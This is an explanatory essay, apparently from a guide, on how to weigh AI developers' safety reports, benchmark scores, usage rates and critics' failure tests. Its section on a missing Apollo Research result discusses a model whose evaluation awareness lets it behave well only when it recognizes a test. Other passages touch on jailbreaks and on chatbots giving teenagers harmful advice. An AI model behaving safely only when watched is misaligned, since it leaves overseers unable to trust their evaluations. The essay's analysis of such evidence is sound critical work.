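Actual readers are less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of the theory's simplest version. One participant, the sender, has a secret number and can reveal it truthfully or say nothing. Another, the receiver, then guesses the number. Receivers earn more when the guess is accurate and senders earn more when it is high, so by the unraveling argument only the lowest number should stay hidden.

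Senders revealed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones because they expected receivers to be lenient when a number was missing, and on average they were right. Many receivers were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback on how their earlier guesses had turned out. Someone who reads an AI safety report rarely learns what the missing result was, and so gets little chance to improve.

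*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) builds on this experiment. When there was one secret number from 1 to 5, senders revealed it 57.2% of the time overall, but only 16.5% of the time when it was a 1 or a 2. If all five numbers came up equally often, nearly four in five of the hidden numbers were a 1 or a 2. Yet when senders stayed silent, receivers guessed close to 3, as if the silence had nothing to do with the number.

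Farina and Leccese then gave senders two numbers, which they could reveal together, separately or not at all. This is closer to a safety report, where some results appear and others don't. In theory, a sender who reveals just one number must be hiding the worst possible one. Senders expected receivers to grow more suspicious and revealed 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, twice as many as before. Receivers didn't become more suspicious. So a source may publish more bad news because it expects critical readers, even if its readers aren't critical.

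Naive readers can't fully explain why sources leave things out. Farina and Leccese cite an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) in which the receiver was a computer and so could not be naive, yet some senders still withheld information that the theory predicts they would disclose.

The urn experiment by Farina and colleagues compared hiding evidence with selecting it. When senders could show every ball they had drawn, they often hid the bad ones. When they had many more balls than they could show, they almost never needed to hide anything, because they had good ones to show instead. Receivers made errors of similar size in both situations, but selection distorted their judgement more overall because it happened far more often. A rule that forces sources to show a fixed number of results therefore does little when they have many to choose from. If a law required each developer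 to publish three safety tests, developers would probably publish the three with the best results.

The film industry offers evidence from outside the laboratory, because studios sometimes release films without showing them to critics first. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013) notes that such films tend to be below average in quality, so audiences ought to treat missing reviews as a bad sign. In a study of 1,303 widely released films, *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10 to 30% more domestic box-office revenue. Fans also tended to be disappointed, as one would expect if they had overestimated the film. Brown and colleagues accept that the studios' choice of which films to withhold may explain part of the revenue difference, so it can't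 all be attributed to naive audiences.

### A procedure for missing tests

The first step in reading a safety report is to list the tests one would expect it to include, preferably before reading the results. This list can draw on the developer's report on its previous model, its published safety commitments and its rivals' reports. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists which dangerous-capability tests seven developers reported. It counts more than ten tests on chemical and biological risks for Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek R1. The tests for Claude 4 Opus include a trial of whether the model helps people acquire bioweapons and a test of evading the checks on DNA orders.

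A source can also leave out details of a test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests. Each report included some useful details that the other two left out. If one developer could publish a detail, another developer should have a reason for omitting it.

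The reader next estimates p, the chance that the developer ran each missing test. It is high if the developer ran the test on its last model, promised to run it, or named an outside group to run it. For DeepSeek R1, a reader without further information would have to set p much lower, and so would learn little from the missing results about how R1 might have scored. In the invented case, the former employee who described internal tests gave no number, but a reader who believes that the tests exist should still raise p for them. The reader can then infer more from the developer's silence about those tests.

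The next step is to look for innocent reasons for the omission and check whether each would have stopped publication even if the result had been good. Hazardous content usually passes this test, as does a contract that bars publication whatever the result. An excuse that appears only after the developer has seen the result deserves less trust. In the Los Angeles Times' *Cold shoulder to the critics*, someone who had worked in studio production says that blaming a missing press screening on a shortage of prints is "generally a smokescreen". Film studios usually decide to skip critics after a test audience has seen the film, so they already have a fair idea of how people will receive it.

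The last step is to update on the missing result. Suppose the developer would never publish a bad Spanish result, and would publish a good one unless it had an innocent reason not to. If the result would be bad, the developer is certain to publish nothing. If it would be good, the developer publishes nothing only when it didn't run the test or had an innocent reason to withhold the result.

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Chance that an innocent reason blocks publication | Likelihood ratio of silence, in favour of a bad result |
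|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 2 |
| 90% | 0% | 10 |
| 90% | 30% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 80% | 1.2 |

A developer's record of publishing bad results also matters. If this one has published about half of its bad results in the past, then in the second row the chance of silence after a bad result falls from 100% to 55%, and the ratio falls from 10 to 5.5. Developers that have been candid before therefore get some benefit of the doubt, as they should. All of these inputs are hard to estimate, so a reader will usually have to try several values. Often one input determines the answer, typically whether the innocent reason is genuine.

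### A missing result in a system card

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers a wide range of safety tests. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, evaluated the model, but the card includes no meaningful result from Apollo because the model's evaluation awareness, its tendency to recognize a test as a test, was too high. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the card treats this as a minor procedural detail when it should have been treated as a serious warning.

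There is little doubt that Apollo tried to test the model, so p is close to 1, and the silence would look very bad if there were no innocent reason for it. The reason given, evaluation awareness, is a real one, but it is a good reason to discard only clean results. If a model behaves well in what it recognizes as a test, we learn little about how it behaves elsewhere, but if it misbehaves even then, the finding is still valid.

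The inference then depends on whether Apollo and Anthropic would have reported clear misbehaviour. If they would, the lack of such a report is some evidence against the worst possibility, a model that misbehaves even when it recognizes a test. But the reader mostly wants to know whether the model is safe or only behaves safely when tested. On that question the likelihood ratio is about 1, because either kind of model would have left Apollo with nothing useful to report, so the assessment gives the reader little reason to change their earlier view.

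The explanation also weakens the good results elsewhere in the same card, because a model that recognizes Apollo's tests may well recognize others. The critic is right that the explanation deserved more than a footnote.

Leaked test questions raise a similar issue. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview leaves out MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text. According to *Overview*, a summary of the card, the reason was contamination that could not be resolved, meaning that test material had probably got into the model's training data. Contamination usually inflates scores, so Anthropic may have left out a flattering number, and the omission is only weak evidence that the score was bad. But if the model had scored poorly despite the contamination, Anthropic could have given the same reason for leaving the test out. One way to check is to see how the developer treats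 contamination on tests where its model did well. Anthropic published a 93.9% score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, with an analysis in which the results held up after aggressive filtering for memorized answers. It would help to know why similar filtering could not produce a usable score for MMMU-Pro.

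## How to judge figures that developers publish about their own systems

Outsiders who have checked published test scores have found little sign that developers make them up. But a true figure can still mislead, because the developer chose which tests to quote, how many attempts to make and what to count.

### Whether the numbers are true

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested one model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. It compared its own scores with the published ones.

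| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into a score. None of the gaps is larger than one standard error, and Epoch AI found no significant difference for any model. (Mistral had not published a score, so its figure comes from another evaluator, whose result Mistral endorsed.)

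This check would have missed a small exaggeration, because a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, to count as significant. Six of the seven scores that developers reported were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap across all seven was 1.1 points. The error on that average is about one point, so the difference could be due to chance. Developers may instead have used slightly more favourable settings. Epoch AI warns that its result may not apply to other benchmarks or to the developers' other models.

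Settings probably matter more on tests where the model works through a task with software tools. Reiter (2025), a computer scientist, reports that when Alejandro Cuadron ran the coding test SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 model, he got much lower scores than OpenAI had published. Reiter accepts that OpenAI's set-up might be justified, but he calls it gaming because it made comparison with other systems meaningless. OpenAI's scores could be accurate for that set-up and still be useless for ranking o1 against a rival.

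Readers can seldom find out what settings a test used. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each test result, covering how the test works, who ran it and under what settings, and applies it to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt wording or maximum answer length. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside party's record contained the settings 16.6% of the time and the developer's never did. The results came from a community database, so some settings may have been in the original publication but not copied into the database.

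Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. When several organizations had reported scores for the same pair, the scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's better-looking result, because Epoch AI ran one well-known test under controlled conditions, while the database mixes results from many set-ups. Without knowing the settings, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the set-ups and how much from error or exaggeration.

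### Which tests the developer chose

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, catalogued the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released models in 2025. They counted 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. Of the benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. GPQA Diamond is one of the few in wide use, so the scores Epoch AI checked were of the kind that would be hardest for a developer to misreport unnoticed.

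Most of these scores can't show how a system compares with its rivals, because no rival highlighted a score on the same test. Even when two developers quote the same benchmark, they may say it measures different skills. Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measuring tools. Some of the variety has more innocent explanations, since new benchmarks come out all the time and a model built for coding needs different tests from one built for images. But choosing the tests after seeing the results weakens the evidence, whatever the reason.

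Suppose a developer announces that its model beat a rival on five benchmarks. The reader wants to know whether the model is as good as the rival, with a 50% chance of winning on any one benchmark, or worse, with a 30% chance. If the developer chose the five benchmarks in advance, an equal model would win all five 3.1% of the time and a worse one 0.24% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 13 in favour of the equal model. If the developer instead ran 20 benchmarks and listed five that its model won, an equal model would win at least five 99% of the time and a worse one 76% of the time, so the ratio would be only 1.3.

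(The calculation treats the benchmarks as independent. In practice a model that does well on one mathematics test tends to do well on others, so five wins in the same subject are worth less than five in different ones.)

A reader can spot missing tests by comparing the new report with the developer's report on its previous model, because the developer chose those earlier benchmarks before it had the new results. If most of them are gone, the reader should treat the new list as selected evidence.

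### The best of many attempts

A developer can also run the same test many times and publish its best score. Suppose all the attempts measure models that are equally good, with a true score of μ, and chance adds an error with a standard error of s. The best score falls below some value x only if every attempt does. If F(x) is the chance that one attempt falls below x, the chance that all N do is F(x)^N. When the errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, the average best score is:

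expected best score = μ + s × e(N)

Here e(N) is the expected value of the largest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Number of attempts (N) | e(N) | Expected gain if the standard error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 19 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. Going from 1 attempt to 10 adds 15 points, while going from 10 to 50 adds only 7. A reader can therefore make a useful correction without knowing the exact number of attempts, as long as they know whether it was closer to 3 or 30.

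An error margin doesn't correct for reporting only the best of 27 scores. A 95% interval should contain the true score 95 times in 100, but an interval around the best score misses whenever that score is more than 1.96 standard errors too high. Each attempt has a 97.5% chance of staying below that threshold, so the chance that all 27 do is 0.975^27, or about 50%, and the published interval would miss the true score about half the time.

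The versions tested may also differ in quality, in which case choosing the best is partly good engineering. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds error with the same standard deviation. The measured scores will then have a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the best will be about 28 points above the average. About 14 of those points reflect real quality, and the rest are due to chance and should disappear if somebody tests the chosen version again on fresh questions.

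The best-known dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let certain developers enter several unreleased models under false names and make only one public. They identified 27 such entries from Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories.

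To see how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points and two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. A standard error of that size also means that the last column of the table is about right for this leaderboard, and that 27 equally good entries would give Meta a lead of about 20 points from luck alone.

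A second pair was two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If the versions were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so some of the difference is probably real. But Singh and colleagues describe these scores as "the extreme ends" of what the two versions obtained, which suggests that this comparison is itself somewhat selected.

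How much a developer gains in practice depends on how much its versions differ, and the simulation in the paper doesn't settle that. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. These can't both be right for the same simulation, because extra attempts never lower the expected best score. Based on the table, a gain of 100 points from 10 versions requires measured scores with a standard deviation of about 65, while 50 points from 20 versions requires about 27. The Aya-Vision-32B pair fits the smaller number better, but one pair is weak evidence. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* as published at the NeurIPS conference gives no figure for the simulated gain, so neither number is safe to quote.

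Private testing also gives a developer data, because each model entered in the arena collects users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) shared 29.7%. When the researchers trained a model on a mix containing 70% arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A high arena score may therefore partly reflect training on the kind of prompts that arena users write.

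The lead authors disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show their model less often than others. Their interest is a good reason to check the count of Meta's entries, which they worked out from a sample of votes from the site. It has no bearing on the bias from choosing the best score, which anyone can verify by calculation.

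In the leaderboard's defence, private testing has legitimate uses, as Singh and colleagues accept, and people keep voting after a model's release. Once a model has received as many new votes as it had when the developer chose it, half of the gain from luck is gone, and the gain keeps shrinking as more votes arrive. The bias is therefore worst in the first days after a release, when the ranking gets the most publicity. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score and to limit each developer to perhaps three private entries at once. According to the table, a limit of three in total would cut the gain from luck from 20 points to about 8, but a limit of three at once would do much less if a developer could keep entering new sets of three.

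### Rates from real use

For rates among a chatbot's real users, the public depends on what the developer decides to count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is one of the few cases where a developer has published such a count for a serious harm:

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
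| Signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These are rates of distress among users. They don't reveal how often ChatGPT responded badly, though readers can easily take them that way.

OpenAI defined the categories itself, in guides that outside clinicians reviewed. The definitions are not quite consistent. For suicide, the share of users covers "explicit indicators" of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Dividing one share by the other therefore doesn't show how many such messages each person sends.

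The next thing to establish is how OpenAI found the conversations. Its detection system makes two kinds of mistake, missing real cases and flagging people who are fine, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms in order to catch enough real cases. The two error rates connect the true share of users to the measured one:

true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)

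The false-alarm rate is the share of unaffected users whom the system wrongly flags. OpenAI publishes neither error rate, and it doesn't say whether it has already corrected its estimates for them. If 0.15% is the uncorrected output of the detection system, the true share could be very different:

| Share of real cases caught | False-alarm rate | True share of users |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.15% |
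| 80% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.30% |
| 25% | 0.01% | 0.56% |
| any | 0.15% | 0% |

If the system wrongly flagged about one unaffected user in 670, those errors alone would produce OpenAI's whole figure. Even a low error rate per message adds up over a week. If the system reads 100 messages from each user and wrongly flags one message in 100,000, it will wrongly flag about one user in 1,000. OpenAI is right to warn that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on its numbers. The most useful thing it could add is the result of a check in which clinicians read a random sample of flagged conversations and a much larger random sample of unflagged ones.

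The published figure, 0.15%, is the share of users active in a given week who showed signs of suicidal intent. Over a year, the share would still be 0.15% if the same people showed these signs every week, but nearly 8% if they were different people each week. The figure is compatible with both possibilities, and a health service would need to respond very differently to each.

News reports usually convert the share into a number of people, which also depends on the size of the user base. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies the 0.15% to 900 million users and gets more than 1.35 million people a week. The rate was ten months old by then, and OpenAI had warned that it might change materially as the company's methods and users changed. A newer user count makes the estimate look current even though the rate, which is the more uncertain of the two figures, is older.

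The invented case shows how much these two issues can change a reported rate. The developer of the health chatbot reports dangerous advice in 0.01% of conversations. If its screening software catches only one in ten dangerous answers, and staff checks rule out false alarms, the true rate is 0.1%. If only one conversation in ten is about a symptom, and all the dangerous answers occur in those, the rate among them is 1%. This matches the campaign group's figure, so the two published figures can differ by a factor of 100 without either being false.

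### Claims of improvement

OpenAI announced that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. It estimated this from real traffic, comparing the new version with the one from August. OpenAI doesn't give the rate itself, so readers can't tell whether poor responses fell from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found a smaller reduction, of 39 to 52%, relative to an older model, GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on whether a response was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time.

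OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable answers on a new mental-health test rose from 27% for the old version to 93% for the new one, with other language models doing the marking. OpenAI says it built its tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. A test like that can exaggerate progress. Suppose each version reliably fails on one difficult conversation in ten, but not on the same ones. A test made up only of the old version's failures will give the old version 0% and the new one 100%, although neither is safer overall.

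The other scores in the addendum are consistent with some exaggeration of this kind. On two self-harm tests that already existed when the August version came out, unacceptable answers fell by a little under half. On the two new tests, for mental health and emotional reliance, they fell by 90% or more. But OpenAI had also worked hard on those two areas, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the larger drop is real progress and how much comes from the way it built the tests. To its credit, OpenAI also included results that got slightly worse. For example, the rate at which the model invented answers to factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

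OpenAI warns in both documents that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic. But ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that the company admits its tools fail to direct people to help 9% of the time. That figure seems to come from the new version's 91% score on a set of more than 1,000 difficult self-harm and suicide conversations. Multiplying it by the million or so users in the headline would give about 100,000 failures a week, which nothing OpenAI published supports.

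OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly 9 in 10 teenagers on ChatGPT use it for "learning, information, skill-building, or productivity" in a single week. The category is so broad that a teenager who asked one question about a film's running time might count, even if they spent the rest of the week confiding in the chatbot.

In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenage use. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the report says that teenagers use the chatbot for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and that less than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. If the worry is about harm to a small number of heavy users, the second figure is more useful, because an average can hide them. OpenAI also reports that in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break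 appeared, the user took a break or left within five minutes. To judge whether the reminder worked, a reader would need to know what share of similar conversations end within five minutes when no reminder appears.

None of these figures covers how often the safeguards fail. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames the companies' deliberate secrecy for much of the public's ignorance on the subject. Outsiders can run surveys, and one he cites found that 13.1% of people aged 13 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice, but a survey can't establish what the chatbot answered.

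### A checklist

Readers should try to find out six things about any figure that a developer publishes on its own system. The examples use the health chatbot's 0.01% figure.

1. Which version does the figure describe? If the developer updated the chatbot halfway through the count, the 0.01% is an average of two systems, and the current one could be better or worse. (Whether users get the version that the developer tested needs a separate check.)
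2. What were the settings? For a test score these include the prompt, the tools and the length of answer allowed. For the 0.01%, the reader needs to know whether reviewers saw whole conversations or single answers, because some advice is dangerous only in light of what the user mentioned earlier.
3. How many attempts did the developer make? This applies to definitions as well as to test runs. A developer that tried five definitions of "dangerous advice" and kept the one with the lowest rate has published the best of five.
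4. Which results are missing? The developer's last report and the internal tests that the former employee described are the places to start.
5. What is the denominator? A share of messages, of conversations and of weekly users are three different numbers, and a count of dangerous answers means little without knowing how many the screening software misses.
6. Does the wording go further than the figure? "Our chatbot is safe 99.99% of the time" is a stronger claim than "our software flagged 0.01% of conversations". Reuel and colleagues give the example of "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", a score that turns out to come from one particular version of that benchmark, MATH-500. Sometimes there is no figure behind the wording at all. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of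 500 popular open-weight models and found that safety sections often consist of warnings such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone tested the model or what went wrong.

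## How to judge failures shown by critics, journalists and litigants

A developer can count its users' conversations and choose which figures to publish. Its critics can't see those conversations, so they work from failures they produced themselves, received from users or obtained through a court. They also have little reason to publish conversations that went well.

A single authentic failure can still be decisive. If a developer says that its health chatbot never recommends an unsafe dose, one transcript of it doing so refutes the claim. One failure may also be enough to refute a security claim, such as "nobody can get this chatbot to write working malware", because an attacker chooses the prompt and can keep trying. A trick that works once in 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of working at least once in 5,000. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a system's safeguards, can also transfer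 from one developer's systems to another's, as Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*.

But a transcript says little about a rate unless the reader has some idea of how many attempts it took.

### Questions to ask about a transcript

The first question is whether the transcript is authentic. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot, so a screenshot alone is weak evidence. A screen recording is harder to fake, and a link to the conversation on the developer's own site is harder still. It also helps if someone with no stake in the result has looked at the originals. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign organization, published a test of ChatGPT in August 2025, the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous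 advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). The journalists found that the chatbot typically warned against risky behaviour and then gave detailed plans for it.

The developer can also check whether its system gave a reported answer, because it usually has the log. If the developer objects to how a critic obtained the answer but doesn't deny that its system gave it, the answer is probably real.

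An authentic transcript can still mislead if part of it is missing. A chatbot's answer depends on everything it has received, including earlier messages, uploaded files, saved preferences and sometimes memories of past conversations. A user can ask it to play a reckless doctor, then crop that request out of the screenshot. To judge the answer, a reader needs the conversation from its first message, along with any custom instructions.

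The model version and settings also matter. "ChatGPT said this" could refer to any of several models, on a free or paid account, with or without web search. The answer may also have come from the API, the interface through which programmers send prompts directly to a model. The Center tested the same 60 prompts in the app and through the API. In the app, 45 of them led to a harmful answer at some point, compared with 36 through the API, even though the researchers sent each prompt to the API 20 times. The Center suggests that hidden instructions in the app may make the model more compliant. Another possible reason is that researchers using the app could push back when ChatGPT refused, for example by saying that the request was "for a presentation".

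The reader then needs the number of attempts, including any that the critic abandoned. If nobody will disclose it, a plausible range is still useful, as with the single transcript from the health chatbot.

Whether a prompt is too unusual to count as evidence depends on the claim. A prompt that only a professional tester would write is fair evidence about security, but poor evidence about what happens to ordinary users. A rare prompt can still be worth testing. Few people ask a chatbot how to hide an eating disorder, but a parent whose teenager has one has good reason to care about the answer.

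Somebody else should try to reproduce the failure. Success is strong evidence that the transcript is real, but a few unsuccessful attempts prove little. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer 5% of the time, 20 attempts will produce none 36% of the time. At a rate of 1%, that rises to 82%. The developer may also have fixed the problem after the transcript came out, so the test should use the same version if it is still available.

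Longpre and colleagues propose standardized flaw reports, which would make flaws easier to submit, reproduce and prioritize. They also want developers to run disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, which are promises not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. Critics who can report a flaw without legal risk have less reason to be vague about how they found it. The most valuable fields in a report for judging failure rates would be the number of attempts, the number of failures and how the researcher chose the prompts.

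### What the published percentages describe

Campaigners and broadcasters often go beyond single transcripts and run tests with hundreds or thousands of answers. These tests measure how often a system fails, but only on the prompts tested.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) is unusually easy to check because it includes every prompt. Researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight and one wanted to impress friends with drink and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each. They also sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times. They judged 638 of the 1,200 API answers (53%) harmful, meaning that the answers could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels.

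The 53% is the share of dangerous answers among API responses to 60 prompts that the Center wrote about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It is often misread as the share of dangerous answers that teenagers get. The Center doesn't report telling the API that the user was 13. Some of the prompts are plainly requests for help with something dangerous, but a worried parent might ask others, such as "What are legal highs?"

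The test also contains less independent evidence than 1,200 answers would suggest, because repeating a prompt mostly confirmed what the first few answers had already shown. Of the 60 prompts, 24 never produced a harmful answer, and the other 36 produced one 89% of the time, for a total of 638. If the Center had written a different set of 60 prompts in the same way, the result could easily have moved by ten points, whereas treating the answers as 1,200 independent observations gives a margin of error of only about three. The report's key findings state that ChatGPT gave harmful responses "to 53% of prompts", but 53% is the share of answers that were harmful, and 60% of the prompts got at least one harmful answer.

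A later retest shows how hard it is to compare such figures over time. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that the Center sent GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o 120 prompts each. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online-safety site, reports that the questions were the same as before and that the harmful share was 53% for GPT-5, up from 43%. But GPT-4o had scored 53%, not 43%, in the first report.

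If the retest used the original 60 prompts twice each, chance is unlikely to explain that drop, because the earlier answers were so consistent that chance should have moved the result by no more than about five points. So the model behind the name, the settings or the labelling had probably changed. Comparing GPT-5 and GPT-4o in the same round is the right method, so GPT-5 may still be worse, but the gap between them is no larger than the gap between two tests of GPT-4o.

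In March 2026 the Center and CNN published a test of ten chatbots, using accounts for 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the test produced more than 700 answers and that eight of the ten chatbots helped the supposed teenagers plan violent attacks. "Eight of ten" is a share of chatbots, so one that helped in nearly every conversation, as Perplexity and Meta AI did, counts the same as one that helped much less often.

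The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran a test much closer to everyday use. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers on criteria such as accuracy, sourcing and context, according to ASIS International. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

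The 45% figure depends heavily on what counts as an issue. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that 81% of the same answers had some problem, while 20% had major accuracy problems. The 20% figure is the better measure of how often an assistant gets the news badly wrong, because the 45% includes answers that had the facts right but had problems with their sources.

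The products also differed much more than the average suggests. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 31% of all answers, but the rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the other assistants. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%, and Gemini accounted for more than half of the sourcing problems. Broadcasters have an interest in the results, since they compete with AI assistants for the same audience and want credit for their stories. That doesn't make the journalists' judgements wrong, but it is a reason to have outsiders regrade a sample of the answers.

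NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. Its staff take ten false claims in circulation and write three prompts for each: one that is neutral, one that assumes the claim is true, and one that imitates somebody trying to get around the safeguards (Euronews, 2025). So every prompt concerns a known falsehood, and a third of them imitate a would-be propagandist.

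The style of prompt can affect the failure rate more than the choice of chatbot does. For *Mistral Repeats State-Sponsored Disinformation Half the Time When Prompted*, NewsGuard tested Mistral's chatbot Le Chat in French. Le Chat repeated a false claim in 1 of 10 answers to innocent prompts, 7 of 10 to leading prompts and 9 of 10 to malicious ones. NewsGuard's overall figure is 57% because it gives the three styles equal weight. If 95% of the people who ask about these claims asked innocently, 4% asked a leading question and 1% were malicious, the same results would give 13%. That figure is also uncertain, because 1 failure in 10 innocent prompts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

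In NewsGuard's best-known comparison, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), chatbots repeated a false claim in response to 18% of prompts in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If every other answer debunked the claim, correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts they answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, which is worse but far from double. NewsGuard attributes the increase to the fall in refusals, and whether the change is bad depends on how much one values a refusal.

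It also matters whether a refusal counts as a failure. For NewsGuard's monthly audit of July 2025, *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) looked at how readily chatbots repeat false claims or decline to answer. Between the two Augusts, the share of false answers nearly doubled, but the combined share of false answers and refusals fell from 49% to 35%.

The January 2026 edition of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers 11 chatbots and gives a rate of more than 28%. This may be an improvement on August, but each edition tests different false claims taken from current news, so the rates aren't directly comparable. NewsGuard's web page for the May 2026 edition announces the same kind of test but gives no percentage. Readers should ask why, as they would if a developer had left it out.

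| Test | Figure | What the figure is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2025 | 53% | API answers to 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs |
| The Center and CNN, 2026 | 8 of 10 | Chatbots that helped supposed 13-year-olds plan attacks |
| EBU, 2025 | 45% | Answers to news questions, counting any significant issue |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Over 28% | Answers to prompts about ten known false claims |

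None of these tests can measure how often a problem occurs in actual use. The Center came closer in 2026, when it estimated how common a type of image was among those made by Grok, xAI's chatbot. It drew a random sample of images that Grok had already published, so users rather than the Center had written the prompts. If 100 of 1,000 images in a hypothetical sample are harmful, the share among all the published images is probably between 8% and 12%. This method only works where outputs are public. It doesn't cover images that users made in private, and nobody outside OpenAI can draw such a sample from ChatGPT conversations unless a court orders it.

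### The New York Times v. OpenAI

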